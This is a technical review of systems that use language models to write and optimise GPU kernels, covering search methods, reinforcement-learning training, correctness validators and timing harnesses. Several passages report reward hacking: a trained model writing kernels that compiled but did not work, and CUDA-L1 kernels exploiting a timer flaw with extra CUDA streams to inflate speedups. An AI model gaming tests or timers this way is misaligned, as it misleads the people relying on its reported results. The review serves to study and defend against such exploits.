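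Long computations are also hard to search because, when a kernel for a whole neural network gives the wrong answer, it is difficult to find the faulty part. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model split the PyTorch program into smaller ones. The system checks that these still produce the original output when joined, then searches for a kernel for each part. If it finds no working kernel for a part, it splits that part again. In one image model, the system found no working kernel for a large block until it had split the block in two. The complete program was then correct but ran at only 0.53 times the speed of `torch.compile`. It became much faster when the system rejoined the two halves, using their working kernels as a starting point.

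One study compared three methods with Claude Opus 4.5, each with 160 kernels per problem. Beam search keeps the best few kernels in each round and derives new versions from all of them. MKEvolve does the same for each part.

| Method | Level 2 correct | Level 2 at least as fast as `torch.compile` | Level 3 correct | Level 3 at least as fast as `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 68% | 3% | 72% | 14% |
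| Beam search on the whole kernel | 96% | 36% | 88% | 26% |
| MKEvolve | 99% | 49% | 94% | 34% |

MKEvolve also used 15 to 30 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than beam search on the whole kernel. But many of the parts it generated were still slow, and replacing those with ordinary PyTorch raised the last figure in the table from 34 to 60 per cent. So a good system also needs a way to decide when to leave an operation to PyTorch.

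### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) describes a search that keeps a large collection of programs and works on many of them at once. The user supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which runs and scores each candidate program. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier programs from its database in a prompt. Two language models then propose changes: Gemini Flash, which quickly produces many ideas, and the slower but more capable Gemini Pro. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the best go into the database for use in later prompts.

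If the database kept only the fastest programs, they would soon all look alike. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that prevent this. The island method divides the programs into groups that develop separately. MAP-Elites sorts the programs by a property such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual design can stay in the database even if it is not yet the fastest.

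DeepMind reported two results for kernels. In the first, AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that a matrix multiplication kernel uses to divide matrices into tiles, without changing the kernel's arithmetic. This made the kernel, which Google uses to train Gemini, 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A bad tiling rule makes a kernel slow but doesn't make its results wrong, so the main risk was that the new rule would work well only for the matrix sizes used in the search. According to AlphaEvolve's white paper, the team collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the rule on the other half. The kernel runs on Google's own TPU chips, so it is not strictly a GPU kernel.

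In the other result, AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel for GPUs up to 32.5 per cent faster by editing the low-level code that a compiler had produced. Engineers normally leave this code alone because the compiler has already optimised it heavily, and an edit could easily break the computation. According to the white paper, the evaluator compared each version with the unmodified code on random inputs, and human experts reviewed the final version.

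These gains are smaller than those on KernelBench, but AlphaEvolve was improving code that specialists or a compiler had already tuned. Most KernelBench speedups are over plain PyTorch, a much weaker baseline. DeepMind reports that the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

Others have since used AlphaEvolve or copied its method. The 2026 paper applies it to homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer also used an evolutionary search, though the company later withdrew its claimed speedups.

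### Training with rewards

A search can only combine ideas that the model can produce, so another approach is to train the model itself. In a small experiment, METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels its agents had found for Levels 1 to 3. GPT-4o then nearly caught up with o3-mini on the new Level 5 tasks.

Good kernels for a model to learn from are scarce. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) notes that CUDA makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the Stack, a large collection of code used to train models. Most developers therefore turn to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks but no example solutions. The model writes several kernels for a task, and a harness compiles, tests and times them. Each kernel gets a number called a reward, and training then makes the model more likely to write kernels like those with high rewards.

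The obvious reward is the speedup, with 0 for a wrong kernel, but it works badly. A common training method called GRPO compares kernels for the same task with one another. If a kernel's reward is r, it gets the weight

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Kernels with a positive weight become more likely, and those with a negative weight less likely. Take a group of four kernels, one wrong and three correct, where the last has an extreme speedup:

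| Kernel | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −0.69 |
| As fast as PyTorch | 1.0 | −0.55 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | −0.48 |
| 17.5 times as fast | 17.5 | +1.73 |

Training discourages the kernel with a 1.5× speedup almost as much as the incorrect one, even though it is a good kernel. If the fourth kernel had reached only 1.1× instead of 17.5×, the 1.5× kernel would have had the highest weight in the group. A speedup of 17.5× is also quite likely to be a timing error or an exploit, which the model would then learn to repeat.

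Speedups also depend on the task. Tripling the speed of an inefficient reference program may be easy, while a 5 per cent gain over a tuned NVIDIA library routine may take skill. A model trained with raw speedup as its reward therefore gets the most reward from the easy tasks.

### Kevin-32B and CUDA-L1

Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 KernelBench tasks. The reward was 0 for a wrong kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one. When they tried also rewarding code that merely compiled, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but did not work.

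Kevin's main innovation was to train the model on series of four attempts, showing it the test results after each one. A poor kernel can be a useful step towards a good one, so each attempt also earns 40 per cent of the next attempt's score, 16 per cent of the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but half as fast as PyTorch, and the third is correct and twice as fast as PyTorch. Their own scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3. Leaving out the fourth attempt, their rewards are 0.69, 1.72 and 2.3.

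The researchers tested Kevin on 100 other tasks, with 16 series of eight attempts on each. It found a correct kernel for 82 per cent of the tasks and reached a mean speedup of 1.10×, compared with 56 per cent and 0.53× for the original QwQ-32B. A version trained on single attempts solved just as many tasks but reached a mean speedup of only 0.85×. Training could not go on for long, because the model became unstable. The first warning sign was that it started its reasoning with phrases such as "Okay Amigos" instead of QwQ-32B's usual "Okay", and it later began to produce nonsense.

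*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts speedups into the prompt as well as the reward. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels for the task with their measured speedups, and the model has to explain why one is faster before it writes its own. The mean speedup on KernelBench was 3.12×, compared with 2.41× for ordinary GRPO training without these comparisons.

The original abstract of *CUDA-L1* gave much larger speedups, with an average of 17.7× and a maximum of 449×. The current version reports that 82 of the 250 kernels from the first implementation had exploited a flaw in the timer, raising the average to about 18×. These kernels ran work in extra CUDA streams, but KernelBench timed only the main one, so the timer could stop before the work had finished. The researchers changed the timer to wait for all the streams. They also had a second model inspect kernels whose reward jumped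 suddenly, and capped rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

A few extreme results still raise the revised average, and the median speedup is only 1.42×. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a post by the developers at DeepReinforce, explains the largest, a 120× speedup. The task runs a convolution and normalisation, replaces every positive number with zero, and then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is always zero, so the kernel skips the calculation. This is another faulty task of the kind that METR removed. A 64× speedup in the same post is more legitimate, but it was possible only because the reference program was so wasteful. The program builds a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of nearly all zeros and multiplies another matrix by it. The model replaced this with one line of PyTorch that scales each row, and did not write a kernel.

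### CUDA Agent and KernelZero

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of CUDA-L1 in *CUDA Agent*. Its developers trained and tested the model on the same 250 tasks, so the result shows how much they could speed up those tasks, but not how the model would do on new ones. For their own system, the researchers, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, created 6,000 training tasks by having a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations at a time. They removed tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's, had constant outputs, or took less than 1 millisecond or more than 100 milliseconds to run.

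CUDA Agent starts from Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters. The model works as an agent and can compile, test and profile its kernels over as many as 150 turns in training. It earns one of four rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | −1 |
| Correct, but not clearly faster than eager PyTorch | 1 |
| More than 5 per cent faster than eager PyTorch | 2 |
| More than 5 per cent faster than both eager PyTorch and `torch.compile` | 3 |

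A 20× speedup therefore gets no higher reward than a 1.1× speedup over both baselines. This limits the damage from timing errors and allows hard tasks to yield as high a reward as easy ones. To test the idea, the researchers trained another version with the raw speedup over `torch.compile` as its reward. That version was correct on 96.8 per cent of the KernelBench tasks, against 98.8 per cent with the stepped reward, but it beat `torch.compile` on only 60.4 per cent, against 96.8 per cent. Its average speedup over `torch.compile` was 1.25×, against 2.11×. This is the clearest evidence that raw speedup is a poor reward, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

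The researchers also made cheating harder. File permissions stop the agent from changing the scripts that test and time its kernels. The harness blocks PyTorch's ready-made functions, so the agent cannot call the operation it is supposed to replace. The agent cannot access the web, and the timer stops only after the GPU has finished. The harness still checks correctness on five random inputs per task, as in the original KernelBench.

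*KernelZero* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, late September 2026) addresses how to choose training tasks, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves. *KernelZero* trains two 7-billion-parameter models, a Proposer that invents PyTorch programs and a Coder that writes kernels for them. The Proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the share of the Coder's kernels that are correct. The reward is 1 when half the kernels are correct and 0 when all or none are, so the Proposer has to find harder tasks as the Coder improves.

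The Coder gets a reward of 1 for each correct kernel and 0 for a wrong one. It can get a bonus for speed only on tasks where at least half its kernels are correct. The bonus depends on where a kernel's speed falls between those of the slowest and fastest correct kernels in its group, so it is capped even for extreme speedups. In tests with other thresholds, the bonus had little effect. A model that never received it wrote kernels at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on 9.75 per cent of tasks. With a 90 per cent threshold, the figure was 11 per cent, a difference of two or three tasks in 200.

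KernelZero is good at writing correct kernels for such a small model. On its first attempt in CUDA, it gets 75.8 per cent of Level 1 tasks right, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 76.4 per cent, and it does slightly better than Claude on Level 2. But its CUDA kernels beat PyTorch on only 17.6 per cent of Level 1 tasks and 2.4 per cent of Level 2 tasks, compared with 43.9 and 65.4 per cent for its Triton kernels. The researchers say this is because Triton makes tiling and fusion easier to express, while the CUDA kernels are measured against NVIDIA's libraries but can't call them.

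The headline results of the four trained systems cannot be ranked against one another, because each team measured something different:

| System | Kernel that counts | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B | best of 128 | eager PyTorch | mean 1.10× |
| CUDA-L1 | one per task, on tasks used in training | eager PyTorch | mean 3.12×, median 1.42× |
| CUDA Agent | best in a run of up to 200 turns | `torch.compile` | geometric mean 2.11× |
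| KernelZero (CUDA) | a single attempt | eager PyTorch | faster on 17.6% of Level 1 and 2.4% of Level 2 |

### Costs and the value of more attempts

Search's main advantage is that it needs no access to a model's weights, so it works with the strongest commercial models and can use a better one as soon as it comes out. Training has also produced large gains. In the same agent loop, Seed1.6 averaged 0.69 times the speed of `torch.compile` before training and 2.11 times after, compared with 1.46 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so a trained model's lead over general ones may not last long.

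A small trained model can also take little compute to run. On Level 1 tasks in Triton, KernelZero writes about 3,800 tokens per attempt, compared with 19,600 for GLM-5.2, a general model about a hundred times its size. But training such a model takes a lot of compute. CUDA Agent's developers used a pool of 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs just to test and time kernels, and CUDA-L1's timing procedure allowed 30 minutes of GPU time for each candidate. Training therefore makes sense only for a team that needs a great many kernels.

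The price of a search varies widely. CudaForge costs about $0.30 per kernel in model fees and takes 26.5 minutes on one GPU. Baronio and colleagues put the cost of the AI CUDA Engineer at about $15 per kernel, and METR spent up to $35 per problem with each model. These searches differed in their models, tasks and number of attempts, so the prices are weak evidence of which method is more efficient.

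Results usually improve with more attempts, but they also depend on how a system uses those attempts. Baronio and colleagues had Kevin generate 128 kernels per task. The mean speedup was 0.65× with 128 separate first attempts, 1.02× with 32 series of four, and 1.10× with 16 series of eight. The original QwQ-32B also did best with the longest series. Revising a kernel after seeing its test results worked better than starting afresh, which is consistent with MKEvolve's poor results with independent attempts.

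In METR's study, the speedup was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, although each further gain took more attempts than the last. When Zhang and colleagues raised CudaForge's limit from 10 rounds to 30 on a sample of 25 tasks, the mean speedup rose from 1.77× to 2.27× but the median stayed at 1.32×, because the extra rounds made only a few kernels much faster.

A longer search also has more chances to find a mistake in the test harness. Because the search keeps the fastest kernel that passes, a single faulty measurement or exploit among 300 attempts can beat every legitimate kernel. Even when every kernel is legitimate, the best measured speed tends to be slightly too high, because the winner is often a kernel whose timing happened to come out well. Timing the winner again in a fresh run removes most of that error.

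## Testing whether a kernel computes the right result

A kernel that runs but returns slightly wrong numbers is harder to catch than one that crashes or does not compile. In the Scaling Intelligence Lab's 2025 tests, reasoning models failed less often than other models, mainly because more of their code ran. All the models had about equal trouble getting the numbers right.

### The usual test and its tolerance

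The usual test, like KernelBench's, uses a few sets of random inputs, all of the same shape. If the kernel returns k where the reference returns r, the test accepts the number when

|k − r| ≤ t + t × |r|

where t is the tolerance. The first t allows for small differences near zero, and the second part grows with the size of the result.

Take one entry of a matrix product that sums 4,096 products of random numbers between 0 and 1. The average product is 0.25, so the entry is about 1,024. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows an error of about 10, a tolerance of 0.001 an error of about 1, and a tolerance of 0.00001 an error of about 0.01. (FP16, in the table below, is a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits.)

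| Kernel | Typical error | t = 0.01 | t = 0.001 | t = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but adds in a different order | about 0.001 | passes | passes | passes |
| Leaves out the last product | about 0.25 | passes | passes | fails |
| Stores the result in FP16 | up to 0.5 | passes | passes | fails |
| Stores the result in BF16 | up to 4 | passes | fails | fails |
| Leaves out the last 16 products | about 4 | passes | fails | fails |

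Only the tightest tolerance catches the kernel that leaves out one product, a common result of an off-by-one mistake. But that tolerance also rejects the FP16 kernel, which some users would be happy with.

A tight tolerance can reject correct kernels too. If the inputs include negative numbers, the products partly cancel and some results are close to zero, where a tolerance of 0.00001 allows an error of only 0.00001. Two correct FP32 kernels that add 131,072 such products in different orders can easily differ by more than that.

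A kernel that returns only zeros can pass even a tight tolerance. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a KernelBench task that applies softmax to 393,216 numbers. The largest correct output on the benchmark's inputs is about 0.000004, so an all-zero kernel passes at a tolerance of 0.01 and would pass even at 0.00001.

A better method is to derive the tolerance from the task. A tester can run the reference in both FP32 and FP64 and measure how much the results differ. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance at four times the 99th percentile of that difference, with a small minimum, and gives no verdict if the relative tolerance would exceed 0.001. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) instead calculates the tolerance for reordered sums, which grows with the square root of the number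 of terms because random rounding errors partly cancel.

### Kinds of error and how to find them

Du and colleagues measured what KernelBench's test misses by planting faults in correct CUDA kernels for 188 of its tasks. They made small automatic changes, such as swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a check, and kept the 7,384 faulty versions for which they could find a valid input that exposed the fault. The benchmark's five random inputs, with a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9 per cent of them:

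| Kind of fault | Number planted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + instead of − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Wrong index into an array | 749 | 14.4% |
| Wrong behaviour in special cases, such as ties | 858 | 14.9% |
| Edges of the data | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% |

To measure how often models make each mistake, which the rates do not measure, Shah and Shrestha ran stricter checks on 2,638 generated Triton kernels. The kernels came from the public training data of a system called Dr. Kernel, whose own pipeline had accepted them.

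A kernel can give the right result at one input size and the wrong result at another. For example, a kernel that processes 1,000 numbers in blocks of 256 needs four blocks. If the code rounds 1,000/256 down, it uses only three and leaves out the last 232 numbers. The same code works with 1,024 numbers. Benchmark sizes are usually multiples of the block size, so benchmarks usually miss this error. Tests can catch it by using sizes such as 1, a prime number, and one more or one less than a multiple of the block size. In the Dr. Kernel set, 18.1 per cent of the kernels that could take a different input shape failed when given one.

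A kernel can give wrong results if its threads are not synchronised. A barrier makes each thread in a block wait until the others have finished writing to shared memory. Without it, a thread may read an old value in some runs but not others, depending on timing. Running the kernel repeatedly on the same input may reveal the error. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks for races and invalid memory accesses while a kernel runs, may also detect it. Shah and Shrestha found that 4.9 per cent of kernels did not give bit-identical results across five runs. Some of these kernels may be correct, since atomic additions also change the last digits from run to run.

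**Uninitialised memory.** A new output array contains whatever was in that memory before. A kernel that adds to the array without clearing it, or doesn't fill every position, can still pass a test if the old contents happen to be zeros. It can also pass if they happen to be the right answer, as METR suspected in one case. Testers can first fill the array with NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0), so that any position the kernel misses is easy to detect. They should also call the kernel more than once. One kernel in the KernelAudit study, `exp_sqrt`, was right on the first call and wrong on the second and third.

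In FP32, the exponential of any number above about 88.7 is too large to represent and overflows to infinity. A softmax kernel can avoid this by first subtracting the largest input from all of them, which leaves the result unchanged. Du and colleagues' version of KernelBench draws random inputs between 0 and 1, so a kernel without the subtraction passes no matter how many the tester tries, even though it would fail on large enough inputs.

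Test inputs can also be so extreme that a correct kernel fails. Du and colleagues found that this happened when they scaled the inputs by 300 on a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs. The problem affects a method described in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), which varies the inputs widely and compares the results with a 64-bit reference. In Sarkar's own test, the method flagged all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. But when Du and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description, their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. Testers should therefore first try every new input on a kernel known to be correct.

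A kernel can lose NaNs and infinities that the reference keeps. For example, a ReLU kernel that computes `x > 0 ? x : 0` turns NaN into 0 because `NaN > 0` is false, while PyTorch's ReLU keeps the NaN. Mishandling these values was the most common fault in the Dr. Kernel set. Of the kernels Shah and Shrestha could test for it, 34.2 per cent returned ordinary numbers where the reference returned NaN or infinity, or otherwise put NaNs and infinities in the wrong places. This can hide the first sign of a problem in training, but it may not matter for a service that never produces such values.

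That choice greatly affects Shah and Shrestha's main result, that 39.5 per cent of the kernels were broken whatever the tolerance. Without this check, the figure is 8.7 per cent. They also examined by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's test accepted and theirs rejected. Sixteen were clearly broken, the verdict on eight depended on the tolerance, and seven fell outside the scope of the test.

A kernel can get a long sum wrong if it keeps the running total in FP16. The format cannot represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, and a kernel that adds 4,096 ones this way stops at 2,048, half the right answer. Good kernels read 16-bit inputs but keep the running total in FP32. Testers can check which format a kernel uses for the total by comparing its sum of many positive numbers with a 64-bit reference. In the Dr. Kernel set, 13.8 per cent of the kernels tested for this failed.

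A test of the forward pass doesn't run the backward kernel, so it can't catch wrong gradients. A tester can compare the kernel's gradients with the ones PyTorch derives automatically. Another method is to change one input x by a small amount h in each direction and compare the gradient with (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h). This also catches errors in the reference's own backward code, but it needs 64-bit arithmetic because subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors.

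Choosing inputs carefully works much better than adding more random ones. Du and colleagues selected two inputs per task that together caught 98.0 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 83.1 per cent for KernelBench's five. On faults they had not used to choose the inputs, two inputs per task still caught 94.8 per cent. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden tests on altered input values and tightens the tolerance to 0.001. When Du and colleagues tested these changes, the hidden tests caught another 4.0 per cent of the faults and the tighter tolerance a further 4.5 per cent. Neither change affects the shape of the data, so many edge and index faults still go undetected.

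### KernelMutate

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, November 2026) planted faults too, then tested 838 CUDA kernels that AI systems had already produced.

They made 1,646 small changes to 90 kernels and discarded 571 versions that did not compile or could not be tested fairly. The usual test, which uses up to five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, caught 539 faults. A longer search found inputs on which another 77 versions gave different results from the original kernel, so the usual test had missed 12.5 per cent of the known faults. Specially constructed values exposed 69 of the 77, and further random inputs exposed only five. The true share could be higher because another 450 changes remain unresolved. They may be harmless, or the search may have missed the inputs that would expose them.

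The researchers tested the 838 released kernels, which came from CUDA-L1, the AI CUDA Engineer and a set of KernelBench samples, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for FP32. A test with five random inputs accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and was inconclusive for 113. With 32 random inputs, the test rejected only 179. A broader suite that used 21 patterns of values and also covered other number formats found a problem in 692.

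That total makes the kernels look worse than they are. Of the 548 accepted kernels, the tests found an FP32 discrepancy in 136, or about a quarter. Another 362 had trouble only with 16-bit inputs, and 359 of those would not run on them at all. Their developers had not clearly promised 16-bit support. Even an FP32 discrepancy does not always mean a wrong result. One program returned the right output but overwrote its input, which the reference does not do.

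The broader suite also raises false alarms. On a separate set of 26 kernels, it found all ten planted bugs but flagged seven of the 16 kernels labelled correct, all on inputs close to overflow. Testing with the five random inputs caught the same ten bugs with no false alarms, although these bugs were evidently easy to find. Li and colleagues also tried a version that reads a kernel's source code to choose its tests. It flagged the same 692 kernels using 26 per cent less computing time and raised two false alarms instead of seven. But for 16 of the accepted kernels, it found only a 16-bit problem, whereas the full suite had found an FP32 one.

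A program for an image network passed 24 tests even though its published code used PyTorch and never called the custom kernel it contained. When the researchers connected the kernel, it returned an array with three dimensions instead of four, and the next layer stopped with an error.

### KernelAudit

*KernelAudit*, by the same team, tests validators, the programs that accept or reject kernels. It judges each kernel against three requirements: the results must be right, the kernel must do the main work itself unless the task allows a library routine, and the timing must cover all the work.

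Researchers audited 716 kernels and compared the verdicts with those of six validators, two of which they rebuilt from published descriptions. The audit passed 172 kernels, failed 397 and reached no verdict on 147. Of the kernels that a validator had accepted and the audit reached a verdict on, 51.7 to 66.9 per cent failed the audit, depending on the validator.

Most of these failures were for using a library routine, not for wrong results. The researchers had imposed the ban on library routines themselves, and the original prompts for the two main collections did not contain a general one. The share of accepted kernels with wrong outputs is a more useful measure of correctness. The table gives this share for the two main collections, from CUDA-L1 and the AI CUDA Engineer. It also gives the number of kernels each validator rejected out of the 96 that passed the audit. Among the validators,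 KernelGYM is Dr. Kernel's test environment, and robust-kbench is a benchmark from Sakana AI. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes robust-kbench. MusaCoder is another system that trains models to write kernels.

| Validator | FP32 tolerance | Accepted kernels with wrong outputs | Sound kernels rejected, of 96 |
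|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 10.1% | 2 |
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% | 0 |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 8.7% | 2 |
| CUDA Agent | 0.01 | 8.4% | 2 |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 4.1% | 8 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% | 12 |

The two validators with tight tolerances accepted about half as many wrong kernels as the others but also rejected more correct ones. Tightening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 brought almost no further benefit. The validators also differ in other ways, so tolerance may not fully explain these results.

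The audit is strict enough to reject many sound kernels. Human reviewers examined 120 of the kernels without seeing its verdicts. By their judgement, it caught about 96 per cent of the faulty kernels but passed only 63 per cent of the sound ones, partly because the reviewers allowed library routines that a kernel openly declared. In a test with five candidates for each of 232 tasks, the audit approved a kernel for only 62 tasks (27 per cent), and one or two of those kernels were unsafe by the reviewers' standard. The six validators approved kernels for 40 to 90 per cent of the tasks, and 15 to 41 per cent of those kernels were unsafe.

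### Batch invariance

A service that runs a language model groups requests from different users into batches whose size keeps changing. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result, to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch.

Many correct kernels give slightly different results for the same request depending on how many other requests are processed with it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a generated attention kernel that uses the number of requests to decide how many parts to split each one into. By its formula, a single long request is split into 64 parts, but when 16 such requests arrive together, each is split into only five. The kernel then adds the same numbers in different groups, and rounding changes the last digits of the result. Both results are well within any reasonable tolerance, so an ordinary comparison with the reference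 accepts them.

The difference can matter because a language model chooses each word based on the previous ones. If two words are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This makes faults hard to reproduce. It can also cause problems in reinforcement learning, where the system that generates answers and the one that trains on them may compute different probabilities for the same text.

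Bao and colleagues examined 131 released kernels. In 83 of them, an item's result should not depend on the batch it is in, but in 19 of those 83 it did. They then built BIEvolve, which adds two checks to an existing kernel-writing agent. Before the usual correctness test, a program traces the source code to see whether the batch size affects settings such as the number of parts a sum is split into. After that test, the harness runs the same item alone and in larger batches, and compares the results bit for bit. A kernel that fails either check is never timed, and the agent gets an explanation of the fault for its next attempt.

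The researchers added BIEvolve to three agents, all using Gemini 3.7 Flash on an H100:

| Agent | Batch-invariant before | Batch-invariant after | Speedup before | Speedup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 40.9× | 35.4× |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 25.8× | 22.7× |
| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 22.9× | 23.3× |
| All three | 67.6% | 91.9% | 28.9× | 26.5× |

The agents kept 91.8 per cent of their speedup overall, and 86.0 per cent on tasks where the original kernel had depended on the batch.

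The source-code check and the bit-for-bit test each catch faults that the other misses. Of 100 kernels known to depend on the batch, the source-code check found 83, the bit-for-bit test found 55, and together they found 92. They wrongly rejected 2 per cent of kernels with no known fault. The bit-for-bit test tries only a few batch sizes, so it may miss a kernel that switches methods at another size.

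### Kernels for training

Training repeats the same computation many thousands of times, and each step starts from the result of the last. If each step adds an error of size e in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and total around 100e after 10,000 steps. If the errors all point the same way, they total 10,000e. The usual test measures only the size of each difference, so it can't distinguish these cases. A tester should also check whether the average signed error is close to zero.

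*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a real failure to this kind of bias. For more than two years, users had reported that training the language model GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16 could go well for several thousand steps before the model's error suddenly shot up. The paper attributes this to rounding errors that kept pushing in the same direction, combined with a growing similarity between the patterns in the model's updates. Using FP32 or ordinary attention prevented the failure but was slower. Human experts wrote FlashAttention, and a short test would have missed the problem in their kernel too.

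There is much less evidence on generated backward kernels than on forward ones. Lin and colleagues compared seven kernel benchmarks and found that only their own fully included backward passes, while one other included some. Lange and colleagues' robust-kbench also covers them. Their system, which uses language models to screen kernels before the GPU tests, produced working backward kernels that ran faster than PyTorch. The speedups were smaller than for forward kernels, which reached 2.5×. *KernelArc* (2026) includes a backward kernel written with the Kimi K3 model for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each word to a few specialised parts of a network. The kernel is one of a handful of case studies, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

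The large audits do not fill this gap. Shah and Shrestha have a gradient check, but they couldn't use it on the Dr. Kernel set, which contains only forward kernels. They used it instead on a backward kernel they had written by hand, then trained five kinds of small model with that kernel. Four of the five reached the target within 300 steps. An early version produced NaNs until they fixed an overflow. A trial like this is a sensible minimum for a generated kernel too, though 300 steps would not have exposed the FlashAttention failure.

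### An order for the checks

Quick checks that reject many kernels should come first. A kernel that passes every check may still fail when it runs alongside other new kernels, or on an input that wasn't tested. Only a machine-checked proof can rule out failures on untested inputs.

1. Confirm that the program actually calls the new kernel.
2. Compare its output with a 64-bit reference on ordinary random inputs, using a tolerance based on the reference's own rounding error.
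3. Change the shapes, including sizes just above and below a multiple of the block size.
4. Try negative, zero, tiny and very large values, after checking that a known correct kernel passes on them. Add NaN and infinity if the kernel must treat them as PyTorch does.
5. Fill the output memory with NaN, run the kernel several times, and use Compute Sanitizer to look for races and invalid memory accesses.
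6. Test every number format the kernel is supposed to support, with sums as long as those in real use.
7. If the service needs repeatable answers, run the same request alone and in batches of many sizes, and compare the results bit for bit.
8. For a training kernel, check the gradients and the average signed error, then train a small model with the new kernel and the reference side by side for as many steps as the budget allows.

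## Measuring whether a kernel is faster

Once a kernel passes its correctness checks, the harness times it. Most kernels finish within a few milliseconds, and the state of the GPU's memory and clock can change the measured time by more than the kernel's real gain. The reported speedup also depends on the baseline and on how the testers average the results.

### The timing loop

This PyTorch code shortens a timing loop from Menlo's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a guide by an AI company that writes its own kernels:

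```
for _ in range(10):
    kernel(x)                  # warm up

for i in range(100):
    cache.zero_()              # clear the L2 cache
    start[i].record()
    kernel(x)
    end[i].record()

torch.cuda.synchronize()       # wait for the GPU
times = [s.elapsed_time(e) for s, e in zip(start, end)]
```

The first run of a kernel includes one-off work, such as loading code onto the GPU. In an example Menlo takes from a PyTorch tutorial, a matrix product took 2,775 microseconds the first time and 22 the second. A harness that timed the baseline on its first run and the new kernel on its second could therefore report a speedup of over 100× between two identical programs. Some warm-up effects last much longer. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) describes series of 1,024 measurements in which the time to read an input matrix drifted by 43 per cent as the memory system warmed up. If the harness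 always times the baseline first, the new kernel benefits from this drift. Running the tests in random order prevents that.

The CPU doesn't wait for a kernel after launching it, so an ordinary Python timer may measure only the launch. If the launch takes 10 microseconds and the kernel 5 milliseconds, the kernel looks 500 times as fast as it is. The `start` and `end` markers in the loop are CUDA events. The GPU records their timestamps, and the program waits for the GPU to finish before reading them.

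A very short kernel can instead appear slower than it is, because it can finish before the CPU has queued the end marker. The measured time then includes a gap in which the GPU did nothing. Menlo measured 103.9 microseconds for a kernel that took 71.4 according to NVIDIA's profiler. This usually hides a real speedup, because the gap adds time to even the fastest kernel. Menlo avoids the gap by first queuing an untimed matrix multiplication, which keeps the GPU busy until the CPU has queued the end marker. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for optimising kernels on Intel GPUs, does the same.

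Without the line that clears the cache, each run may read its data from the L2 cache, where the previous run left it. When Menlo forgot this step, one kernel appeared to exceed the GPU's maximum speed. To clear the cache, Lin and colleagues overwrite 256 MB of memory before every timed run. Sul and Ré (*ThunderKittens 2.0*, 2026) found that clearing the cache this way slows the kernel that follows, so they switch between several sets of inputs that together are much larger than the cache.

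Timing a kernel with an empty cache can also give misleading results. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolution kernel that was much faster than PyTorch when timed alone but made the complete image model slower. In the model, the previous layer had just written the convolution's inputs, so they were still in the cache, and the kernel's better way of fetching data from main memory no longer helped.

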